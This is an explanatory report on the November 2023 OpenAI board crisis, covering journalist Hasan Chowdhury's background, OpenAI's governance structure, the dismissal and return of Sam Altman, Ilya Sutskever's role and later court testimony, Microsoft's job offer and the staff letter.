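# Hasan Chowdhury's reporting on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

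## Chowdhury's coverage and the company he was covering

On Friday 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors and nearly all of the staff objected, and by the following Wednesday Altman had an agreement to return. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. Hasan Chowdhury is a business and technology journalist. Business Insider, then called Insider, had hired him two years earlier.

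### The reporter

Insider hired Chowdhury to cover venture capital starting 6 December 2021, according to *Insider hires Chowdhury to cover venture capital* (Roush, 2021). He came from Longitude, a Financial Times publication where he had been a senior editor since October 2020. Before that, he was a technology reporter at The Telegraph for two years. An undated author page on Spectra, an online magazine from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, lists him as a writer for the Financial Times and the New Statesman.

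Covering venture capital overlaps with covering OpenAI. Thrive Capital was leading a sale of the company's shares when the crisis began, and Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global reportedly worked to get Altman back. But a hiring notice from 2021 doesn't establish what Chowdhury's beat was in November 2023.

An incomplete search for this report found no readable article on the crisis under Chowdhury's byline. The report therefore does not list his pieces or their dates and sourcing. The claims about OpenAI that follow come from other outlets, company statements and later accounts, not from him.

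### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it added a commercial arm so that it could raise money while keeping the non-profit's mission, as Fox Business explained in *Meet the OpenAI board members that ousted Sam Altman*. By 2023 the organisation had several layers, and the crisis is hard to follow without knowing about them.

OpenAI, Inc., a charity under US tax law, was at the top of the structure, and its non-profit board governed everything beneath it. The charity owned and controlled OpenAI GP LLC (Fortune, 2024), which controlled OpenAI Global, LLC, the business in which Microsoft and others had invested. OpenAI Global was a capped-profit company, meaning that investors could earn a return only up to a set limit. A holding company owned by employees and other investors held a majority of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft held a minority.

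The people with most of the financial interest in OpenAI did not control it. In an ordinary start-up, large investors usually have board seats or at least votes, and a board that wants to fire a popular founder has to take them into account beforehand. At OpenAI, the charity controlled the business, and investors in the business had no vote on the charity's board. OpenAI had chosen this structure to keep investors from taking control.

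Microsoft had pledged $13 billion to OpenAI, Fortune (2023) reported on 22 November, though other accounts describe a $10 billion investment made up partly of computing credits rather than cash. Estimates of OpenAI's value also varied widely. On the day of the dismissal, Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, called it a $29 billion start-up, while the share sale that Thrive was leading would have valued it at $86 billion. The higher figure is probably the better guide to what investors thought they stood to lose that weekend.

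The phrase "minority stake" needs care, because in December 2023, after British and American competition authorities began looking into the relationship, Microsoft said that it held no stake in OpenAI. Most likely, Microsoft had a right to part of the capped-profit company's profits without ordinary ownership of OpenAI. Either way, it had no say in who sat on the non-profit board or whom that board employed as chief executive. This drew much criticism afterwards. Fortune (2023), covering Altman's formal reinstatement on 29 November, noted complaints about a structure in which a non-profit board could remove the chief executive without consulting the largest investors.

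### The six directors and the rule they used

The non-profit board had six members on the morning of 17 November. Platformer divided them into three employees and three independents in *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

The employees were Altman and two other co-founders, Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, who was chief scientist. The independents were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. According to *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board*, a CNBC profile carried by The Nightly, McCauley had been a director since 2018, held an adjunct post at the Rand Corporation and had earlier run GeoSim Systems, a firm that built an automated system for modelling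 cities. Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and effort available.

OpenAI's bylaws, which dated from January 2016, let a majority of the directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The board had six members, so removal took four signatures. The three independent directors needed one more, and neither Altman nor Brockman was going to sign, so it had to come from Sutskever. He joined them but changed sides within days.

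The four directors who removed Altman could not have done so on their own at the start of 2023, when the board had nine members and a majority was five. During the year, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and former Republican congressman Will Hurd left, and nobody filled their seats. Platformer argued that the board had always mixed public-benefit and corporate interests, and that by November it had arguably tilted away from the corporate ones. The departures of Hoffman and Zilis seem to support this, though D'Angelo was running a technology company throughout. The board's smaller size matters more, because with nine directors the four would have had to persuade a fifth, who might have warned Altman.

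### 17 to 22 November

| Date (2023) | Main events | Chief executive at the end of the day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fri 17 Nov | The board dismisses Altman; Brockman loses the chair and resigns | Mira Murati (interim) |
| Sat 18 Nov | First reports of talks on Altman's return | Murati |
| Sun 19 Nov | Talks fail; the board picks Emmett Shear; Microsoft offers Altman and Brockman jobs | Shear (interim) |
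| Mon 20 Nov | Most employees sign the staff letter; Sutskever expresses regret | Shear |
| Tue 21 Nov | Negotiations go on, with a deal late in the evening | Shear |
| Wed 22 Nov | News of Altman's return spreads; a new board is to take over | Altman (by agreement) |

The board may have made its decision a day before the first date in the table. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, draws on a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey and dates the board's vote to Thursday 16 November. Outsiders could not have known this at the time, and reporters writing that weekend had the announcement but very little information about what came before it.

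Altman learned of the dismissal on a video call at about noon on Friday, Pacific time, with a few minutes' notice at most. Sutskever then called Brockman with the news. Robison's story for Fortune is timestamped 3.40 pm in New York, or 12.40 pm in San Francisco, so the calls and the public announcement all happened within roughly forty minutes. The board said it dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

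Brockman resigned within hours and published his own account of events. He wrote that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened", as O'Brien (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also quit that day. Brockman's statement was the fullest account from anyone directly involved, and few others were available on the first day because the directors said almost nothing after their announcement. Early coverage therefore tilted towards Altman's side, whatever individual reporters intended.

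By Saturday evening, a little over a day after the first reports of the dismissal, *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) described Altman's possible return, which investors were pressing for. The Verge reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman come back, and had then let a deadline pass. Much of this reporting came from unnamed people, some of whom had an interest in making his return look inevitable.

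Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. Semafor, in *Former Twitch Chief Executive Emmett Shear to become interim CEO at OpenAI*, cited people familiar with the talks who still hoped for a deal at 5 p.m. Under the proposal being discussed, the directors would probably have lost their seats. It collapsed later that evening.

The board had meanwhile been looking for someone else to run the company. Nat Friedman, formerly of the software platform GitHub, and Alex Wang of the data company Scale AI reportedly turned down the job. So did Dario Amodei, head of the rival laboratory Anthropic, whom the directors had also approached about a merger. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, accepted. Murati, whom he replaced after two days, was among those who later called for the board's resignation.

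Shear's appointment shows how news spread that weekend. The Information, a subscription site that covers the technology industry, reported it first. Axios's *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) then confirmed it through a separate source and counted Shear as the third chief executive in three days. Semafor credited The Information, so the three outlets provided at most two pieces of original reporting.

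Axios also reported that Altman would not be returning. That was a fair reading on Sunday night, but it was out of date by Wednesday. Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, had just announced that Altman and Brockman "will be joining Microsoft" to lead a new research team, but they never took up the jobs. Anyone assessing an article from that Monday, by Chowdhury or anyone else, needs to know the hour it appeared as well as the date.

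Two articles can also date the same event a day apart without either being wrong, because of time zones. Microsoft dates its announcement 19 November, while some chronologies give the 20th, probably because it came so late on Sunday night that it was already Monday on the East Coast. The final deal also fell on two dates, late on Tuesday in California and early on Wednesday in New York.

On Monday, OpenAI employees threatened in a letter to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed the letter and wrote that he had "never intended to harm OpenAI" (Fortune, 2023). By the end of the day 747 of about 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Three directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, were still holding out. According to an internal memo, "intense discussions" to unify the company were under way, but on Tuesday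 morning it was unclear whether they would succeed.

OpenAI announced that night that Altman would return as chief executive under a new three-member board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair it. The other members would be Lawrence Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay from the old board. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an internal investigation into his conduct. Shear, who had been interim chief executive for about two days, wrote that he was "deeply pleased".

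Altman's formal reinstatement followed the agreement of 21–22 November, on 29 November. He did not rejoin the board until March 2024, after a law firm had finished the investigation. Three new directors joined at the same time: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel at Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

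## Ilya Sutskever and the board's decision

By Saturday 18 November, reporters were treating Ilya Sutskever, who had given the independent directors their fourth vote, as the main figure in the dismissal. He said nothing publicly about it until Monday. He gave his own account much later, in a deposition on 1 October 2025 and on the witness stand in May 2026. Both were part of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots. Musk lost, KQED reported, but many of the people involved in the dismissal testified under oath in the case.

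### What was public that week

The announcement on 17 November did not single out any director. OpenAI (2023) described a "deliberative review process" and listed the four remaining directors, with Sutskever first. Brockman was to give up the chair but keep his job and report to the new chief executive. The directors apparently thought he might accept this.

Brockman's post on X that night made Sutskever central to the story. *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) quoted the post the next day. According to the post, Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday night to ask for a talk at noon on Friday. Every director except Brockman was on the call, and Sutskever himself told Altman he was being fired. The Thursday text is consistent with the date *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives for the vote.

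Brockman's account doesn't show that the decision was Sutskever's. Sutskever was the only one of the four directors who worked at OpenAI, so he was the obvious person to make the calls, whoever had pushed for the dismissal.

Sutskever also defended the board's decision to staff. At a company-wide meeting after the announcement, at least two employees asked him whether it was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript. He denied that it was.

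Reporters who tried to explain the dismissal relied on unnamed sources. The technology journalist Kara Swisher wrote that Sutskever was at the centre of it, that his tensions with Altman and Brockman over "role and influence" had been growing, and that he had won the board over. Bloomberg reported that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023 and that Sutskever had then appealed to several directors. Its sources also described a disagreement between the two men about how fast to commercialise AI. Fortune repeated this claim in Mollman's article and again on Monday in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). Neither article adds independent support for it.

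The language also became more definite. The Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, reported that four directors, "led by Sutskever", had pushed Altman out. Hetzner and Ivanova wrote that he "was believed to play the role of board ringleader", without saying who believed it.

### What Sutskever said under oath

Sutskever's testimony supports much of this. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had considered removing Altman for "at least a year", so he must have begun by about November 2022. The change to his role in October 2023 therefore can't have given him the idea, though it may have affected the timing.

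Sutskever objected to the word "planning", because for a long time removing Altman did not seem feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which he got after a series of board members left.

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) went further, reporting from the trial that Sutskever had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. This is probably too strong. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported only that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. In the deposition, Sutskever said he collected the evidence later, after he had talked to the independent directors and either D'Angelo or all three of them had asked him for supporting screenshots.

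Toner testified similarly about how it began. According to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), she called Sutskever's decision to confide in the directors a starting point but also said there was "no one single cause". Sutskever had not had much contact with her or McCauley earlier in 2023.

Sutskever made his case to the three independent directors in a memo. When Musk's lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination." He kept the discussions from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

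One part of Sutskever's testimony is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was patiently gathering votes against Altman. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at least once supported the idea. Without Toner he would still have had a possible majority, three votes out of five, but he would have lost one of the directors most likely to listen to him. He may have gone along with the idea to avoid alerting Altman, or he may not have had a settled plan.

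Sutskever's description of the process is also hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review" OpenAI described. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Most, possibly all, of his screenshots came from Murati, and he did not check her claims with the other people involved. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to certain employees, but he did not know whether they had and recalled no discussion about it. The independent directors may have done more checking than he knew about, but as one of the four people making the decision, he would probably have heard about a thorough inquiry.

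Sutskever had money at stake when he gave this evidence. He testified in May 2026 that his share of OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and in the deposition he guessed that the company was paying his legal fees. If anything, this gave him a reason to soften his criticism of Altman, so that criticism is somewhat more credible. His criticism of the old board deserves a little more caution, since it suited OpenAI.

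### Murati and Shear

The board first chose Murati to run the company. OpenAI praised her at length in the announcement, noting that she had spent five years on the leadership team and already led research, product and safety. The board expected a "seamless transition" while it searched for a permanent chief executive.

The directors also had a reason, unknown to outsiders at the time, to think Murati would support them. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", Reuters reported. In her own testimony, Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). This does not prove that she wanted the board to dismiss him. She could have complained about Altman and passed on the evidence hoping that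 the directors would rein him in.

She did not side with the board for long. Over the weekend she and other executives pushed for a new set of directors. She also intended to rehire Altman and Brockman and discussed this with D'Angelo. Altman was texting her during his absence, and when he asked whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", she replied, "Sam this is very bad," in an exchange that Ortutay and O'Brien quoted from the trial evidence.

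The directors had not dropped their complaint. On a tense call after the dismissal, they pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception, according to a New Yorker investigation that the blogger thezvi quoted in *OpenAI #16* in 2026. On Sunday night they replaced Murati, their interim chief executive, with Shear. They had wanted her to keep the company steady during a search, but after two days she was working to bring Altman back.

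Shear had even less support inside OpenAI, where dozens of employees announced their resignations in response to his appointment. He promised an investigation into Altman's removal, which was odd because the board that had just hired him had removed Altman two days earlier. The promise suggests that he did not think the board's public explanation was enough, or at least that he knew the staff didn't.

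### Why Sutskever changed sides

Sutskever had badly misjudged how the staff would react. The Wall Street Journal later reported that he had expected employees to cheer. He denied this in the deposition, saying he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He avoided the internet for most of the weekend, Reuters reported, and did not at first know about Microsoft's proposal to take in Altman, Brockman and other employees.

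By then he was also starting to disagree with the three independent directors. That weekend the board held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", especially Toner. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had contacted the other first. The talks ended quickly, which he attributed to practical obstacles on Anthropic's side.

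He also recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner, by his account, replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but he testified that at that point his answer was "definitely" no. He was recalling his colleagues' views two years later, after falling out with them over the outcome, but his testimony explains his reversal better than anything he wrote at the time.

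On Monday 20 November Sutskever posted, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He promised to do everything he could to "reunite the company" and signed the staff letter. He did not write that the board had been wrong about Altman, though many readers probably took the post that way. He testified in 2026 that he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Ortutay and O'Brien, and he still described Altman's conduct as "not conducive to any grand goal", Reuters reported. He seems to have regretted what the dismissal did to OpenAI without changing his mind about Altman, which readers could not have known from the post alone.

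Money is another possible motive, since the crisis threatened the value of everyone's shares. Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever whether, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he had worried about losing his equity. Sutskever said he had not.

News reports from the trial differ on which of his actions Sutskever called a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last throw. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* says he was describing the dismissal, and quotes him as saying that he "didn't want it to be destroyed". Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* says he was describing his call for Altman's return. Observer is more likely to be right, because OpenAI was in no immediate danger of collapse on the Friday of the dismissal but was by Monday.

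### Was he the ringleader?

The description is fairly accurate for the period before 17 November. Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors, favoured dismissing Altman and gave him the news. The reporters who put Sutskever at the centre that weekend relied on anonymous sources, who were right on this point.

"Ringleader" fits the days that followed much less well, and "instigator" is probably a better word. Sutskever's defection on Monday should have ended the matter if he had been leading the board, but D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley held out until late on Tuesday. They no longer needed his vote because they were three of the four remaining directors. Even before the dismissal they were not simply following him, since they had asked for evidence before they acted and supplied three of the four votes.

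The early coverage also missed much of Murati's role. That week's stories described her first as the deputy whom the board had promoted, and then as one of the employees demanding Altman's return. Readers had no way of knowing that she had supplied much of the material against him.

### Departure

Reuters reported that Sutskever voted to reinstate Altman. Sutskever's own position at the company stayed unclear, and in late November OpenAI was "discussing how he can continue his work". Metz (2024), in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, attributes that line to a blog post by Sutskever, but Altman wrote it, which explains why it refers to Sutskever as "he".

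Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. Anand's *Ilya Sutskever, who 'ousted' Sam Altman, exits OpenAI* reports that Sutskever's statement described the company's trajectory as "nothing short of miraculous" and expressed confidence that it would build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) that was "both safe and beneficial". Altman called him "a dear friend".

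Jakub Pachocki, who had resigned in support of Altman on the day of the dismissal, succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. One of Sutskever's complaints to the board in 2023 was that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

In the deposition, Sutskever said he left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" that felt more suitable for a new company. He started Safe Superintelligence that year to pursue what he called a new and different kind of research. He did not mention the events of November in his answer, though it is hard to believe they played no part. He stayed in touch with Altman for some months after leaving, and estimated that they last spoke in late 2024.

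## Microsoft's part and the staff letter

Sutskever was one of more than 700 employees who signed the staff letter on Monday 20 November. The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Without that promise their threat would have been much weaker, because several hundred people can't easily move to a new employer together.

### Microsoft's position

Microsoft had very little warning of the dismissal. Murati called its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. Early reports had put the warning at about a minute before the public announcement. Scott wrote to colleagues that Murati "sounded like she had been run over by a truck". The board had told her only the night before.

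Microsoft had no vote on the non-profit board, but it had some formal power. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 described approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. Such decisions needed a majority of the limited partners, weighted by investment. Microsoft had put in 85% of the total, so it could block them alone. The decisions GeekWire lists do not include the choice of chief executive, and the directors could fire Altman without asking Microsoft. Their proposed merger with Anthropic would probably have needed Microsoft's consent.

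Microsoft also had a lot to lose. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI". In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had sent its board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. On the day of the dismissal Nadella assured customers that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" under a long-term agreement and would keep working with Murati. Microsoft's shares still fell nearly 3%.

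*In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023), written on Sunday morning, said that some people faulted Nadella for depending on OpenAI without securing a board seat, but that Microsoft held the "trump cards". That night, Nadella used the main one by announcing that Microsoft would hire Altman.

### The job offer

Nadella took part in the weekend's talks between Altman and the directors, and some accounts describe him as a mediator. He was also preparing for the talks to fail. At 7.42 am Pacific time on Saturday, he texted Altman that he had "one idea". At 8.25 that evening, he sent Altman a message from Smith about a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence. The legal work was done, and Microsoft could file the papers when the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft would "support Sam in whatever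 way is needed", and Altman replied "kk".

This exchange, which GeekWire found in the court filings, shows that Altman went into Sunday's negotiations knowing Microsoft would take him in if they failed. The directors may not have known this. Nadella was helping one side prepare an alternative to a deal, so "mediator" doesn't fully describe his role.

Nadella announced the hiring of Altman and Brockman late on Sunday, after the board had chosen Shear. Robison (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, thought this gave Microsoft "the best of both worlds", a large stake in OpenAI and two of its founders as employees. The announcement came before the stock market opened on Monday, when Microsoft's shares rose 2% to a record high.

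Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, was less impressed, because Microsoft might still owe OpenAI billions under existing commitments while paying for a second research organisation. OpenAI might also lose too many people to deliver the models Microsoft's products used.

Nadella's later testimony supports Shontell's reading. In his deposition he called the hiring "definitely not my preferred thing" and said the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to join competitors. He told the jury much the same on 11 May 2026, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He said he had wanted to "hang on to the band" and stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI.

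Nadella confirmed in the deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing the OpenAI team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match pay and unvested equity. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reported that at the trial he acknowledged offering up to $29 billion. The lower figure may be an estimate and the higher one a ceiling. Divided among 770 employees, $25 billion is about $32 million each, though the actual shares would have varied widely.

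The offer could matter even to employees who did not know these figures. Someone who resigns in protest normally loses a salary, colleagues and a project. Microsoft was offering to preserve most of that, under the same boss. On Tuesday Scott publicly promised a role that "matches your compensation" to any OpenAI employee who needed one, according to The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*. Nearly everyone had signed by then, so his post can't explain most of the signatures, but the earlier assurance of a job could have influenced the people who signed.

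Other companies were recruiting too. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, and an investor told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. These offers made it easier for individuals to leave, but only Microsoft was offering to take everyone.

### What the letter demanded

The employees wanted all four remaining directors to resign, including Sutskever, who signed the letter. They also wanted the board to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and to reinstate Altman and Brockman. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) quoted the main passage, in which the signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, and that they would do so "imminently" unless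 the board met their demands. They said Microsoft had assured them that it had positions for all of them.

Most of the employees' accusations were about the directors' behaviour since Friday. According to the letter's text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, OpenAI's executives had come to believe that the directors were "negotiating in bad faith" and could not do their jobs. The executives had suggested that the board resign in favour of a "qualified board". Instead, the board replaced Murati within two days, which the letter called "against the best interests of the company". The employees concluded that the directors lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees".

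The most damaging accusation was that the board had told executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever's deposition broadly supports this, although he attributed the remark to Toner and disagreed with it. The remark is defensible for a charity, since a non-profit created to benefit humanity might have to close a business that was doing harm. But the directors had not publicly explained what harm Altman was doing, and employees were being asked to risk their company without being told why.

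### How many people signed

The reported numbers differ mainly because people kept signing the letter all day. Engadget took its first figure from Wired and Kara Swisher and a later one from Bloomberg. McKay updated the count three times in *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. Axios' *OpenAI's drama has two likely endings. Microsoft will like either one* (2023) gives a slightly different total from ChannelNews' *Microsoft Matches Pay For All OpenAI Workers*, which relied on an OpenAI engineer.

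| Time | Signatures | Total staff | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday morning | 505 | 700 | Swisher, in Engadget |
| Monday, 11.45 am | More than 650 | Not given | McKay |
| Monday, just after 2 pm | More than 700 | About 770 | McKay (signatures); Engadget (both) |
| Monday, 6.58 pm | More than 737 | Not given | McKay |
| End of Monday | 747 | 770 | The Irish Times |
| Reports from Tuesday onwards | 743 or about 745 | About 770 | ChannelNews; Axios |

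McKay gives no time zone, but his 2.11 pm figure fits Engadget's update at 2.33 pm Eastern time. The differences between 743, 745 and 747 hardly matter, since all three are about 97% of 770.

The early percentages are less reliable because reports used different staff totals. The 505 signatures were 72% of a staff of 700 but only 66% of 770. OpenAI's staff did not grow by 70 that day, so 700 was probably a rough estimate. Fortune (2023) put the total at roughly 750. A Monday morning article that reported 500 signatures could have been accurate when it appeared, even though the final count was much higher.

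The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an OpenAI employee, according to *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A company spokesperson confirmed that the board had received the letter. A few doubtful names would make little difference, since only about 23 people had not signed.

### Why they signed

Loyalty to Altman and Brockman was a real motive. Scott wrote in his email that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted the two men to express loyalty and say they would resign. The best evidence is that Pachocki and two other researchers had already quit on Friday, before Microsoft announced any jobs, so they gave up their positions without knowing what would replace them.

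The signatures are weaker evidence. Murati signed although she had given Sutskever much of his material against Altman, and Sutskever signed without changing his mind about Altman. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but employees probably felt some pressure to sign once most of their colleagues had.

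Employees also had a direct financial reason to want Altman back. They were the sellers in the share sale led by Thrive Capital, which was due to close in early December. Shontell reported that the money had not arrived and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. After his return, The Information reported that the sale would continue.

Microsoft's offer reduced this risk but probably did not remove it. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* predicted packages of more than $10 million for people who had spent several years at OpenAI. But that was an analyst's forecast, while the share sale would have produced cash within weeks.

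Investors wanted Altman back at OpenAI even more than the staff did, because they could not put money into a team inside Microsoft. Shontell wrote that, as she understood it, one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter. She did not name the firm or her source, so this is not well established. It would be consistent with the investors' other actions. Several were exploring legal action against the board, and Vinod Khosla, an early backer, called on Shear to quit.

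Many employees also feared that OpenAI would collapse. In a post on X quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, the research scientist Noam Brown wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". Sutskever testified that he signed for the same reason. By Monday, OpenAI's customers were asking its rivals Anthropic and Cohere about alternatives. Each new signature also gave other employees more reason to sign, because it made a collapse more likely if the board refused to give way.

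Loyalty probably explains the first resignations better than it explains why 97% of staff signed the letter. By Monday afternoon, signing carried little financial risk, because employees would keep their company and their share sale if the board gave in and could go to Microsoft if it refused. Nobody knows how many would have left, but according to the Financial Times report, the directors were prepared to refuse and find out.

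### The deal

Nadella spent Monday giving interviews. Axios reported that he would back Altman at either company but would not accept OpenAI's existing board and governance. Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*, put Nadella's remark "Surprises are bad" in the headline.

On Tuesday Altman texted Nadella, Scott and later Smith to ask what they thought of possible directors. The version released before the trial had most of the names blacked out, but GeekWire published the names after lawyers introduced an uncensored copy during Nadella's testimony. Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive, but backed off after Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their links to Microsoft's competitors.

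Altman then proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Smith objected to Summers, calling him "so mercurial" and "too risky". Altman said he would accept Summers anyway, adding "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

Musk's lawyers presented the texts as proof that Microsoft had great influence over a board on which it had no formal role. Nadella replied that Altman's side had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The texts partly support both arguments. Neither Greene nor Gordon joined the board, but Summers did despite Smith's objection, so Microsoft's executives had influence over the choice of directors but not a reliable veto. Their objections to Greene and Gordon were about Microsoft's commercial interests rather than OpenAI's mission.

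Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's candidates had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors with enough "maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". He called the old board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said he had never received a specific explanation for the decision, though he suspected "jealousies".

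He also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, Atkins reported. This may be literally true, but it understates what he did, since he publicly rejected the existing board while his company offered OpenAI's employees another place to work. Microsoft was a defendant, which gave him a reason to play down its influence, and Musk's lawyers had chosen the exhibits to emphasize it. The verdict does not settle how much influence Microsoft had, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late.

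The employees got most of what they had asked for. Altman and Brockman came back, though without their board seats. Of the two people the employees had named as possible new directors, Taylor joined the board and Hurd did not. D'Angelo stayed, although the employees had wanted every director to go. Taylor was also to handle the investigation that Altman had accepted. The directors who held out until Tuesday therefore won some real concessions, but Altman had helped choose the people who would oversee the inquiry into his conduct.

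When Altman formally returned, Taylor (2023) wrote that he intended to step away once the transition was complete, but Taylor was still chair in May 2026. Microsoft became a non-voting observer on the board. The Decoder's *Microsoft's billions can't buy a voting seat on new OpenAI board* described this as giving Microsoft more insight into OpenAI without a formal say in its decisions. Microsoft gave up the position in July 2024, removing a possible objection from competition regulators, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

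## Safety, commercialization and candour as explanations

Nadella testified that he never received a specific reason for the dismissal, and the employees who signed the staff letter had not received one either. The only reason the directors had given publicly was that Altman was not consistently candid with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", as Fortune quoted the announcement. According to this candour explanation, the directors dismissed Altman because they could not rely on what he told them. Many reporters and commentators preferred the safety-versus-commercialization explanation, that the directors dismissed him for putting products and growth ahead of caution about the risks of AI.

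### The safety explanation in November 2023

*Who is Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) repeated a claim by Bloomberg's anonymous sources that AI safety was central to Altman's dismissal. They said Sutskever and Altman disagreed about the speed of commercialization and how to reduce harm to the public.

Sutskever's record made the safety explanation plausible. In July 2023 he and his colleague Jan Leike announced OpenAI's "superalignment" project to control AI systems far more capable than people, and warned that such systems could lead to human extinction. Someone with these worries might well want to remove a chief executive who was rushing out products. But this is a guess based on Sutskever's published views, and it doesn't explain why three other directors voted with him.

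Deccan Herald's *The fear and tension that led to Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI* presented the vote as part of an old rift between people who saw AI mainly as a huge business opportunity and people who feared how fast it was developing.

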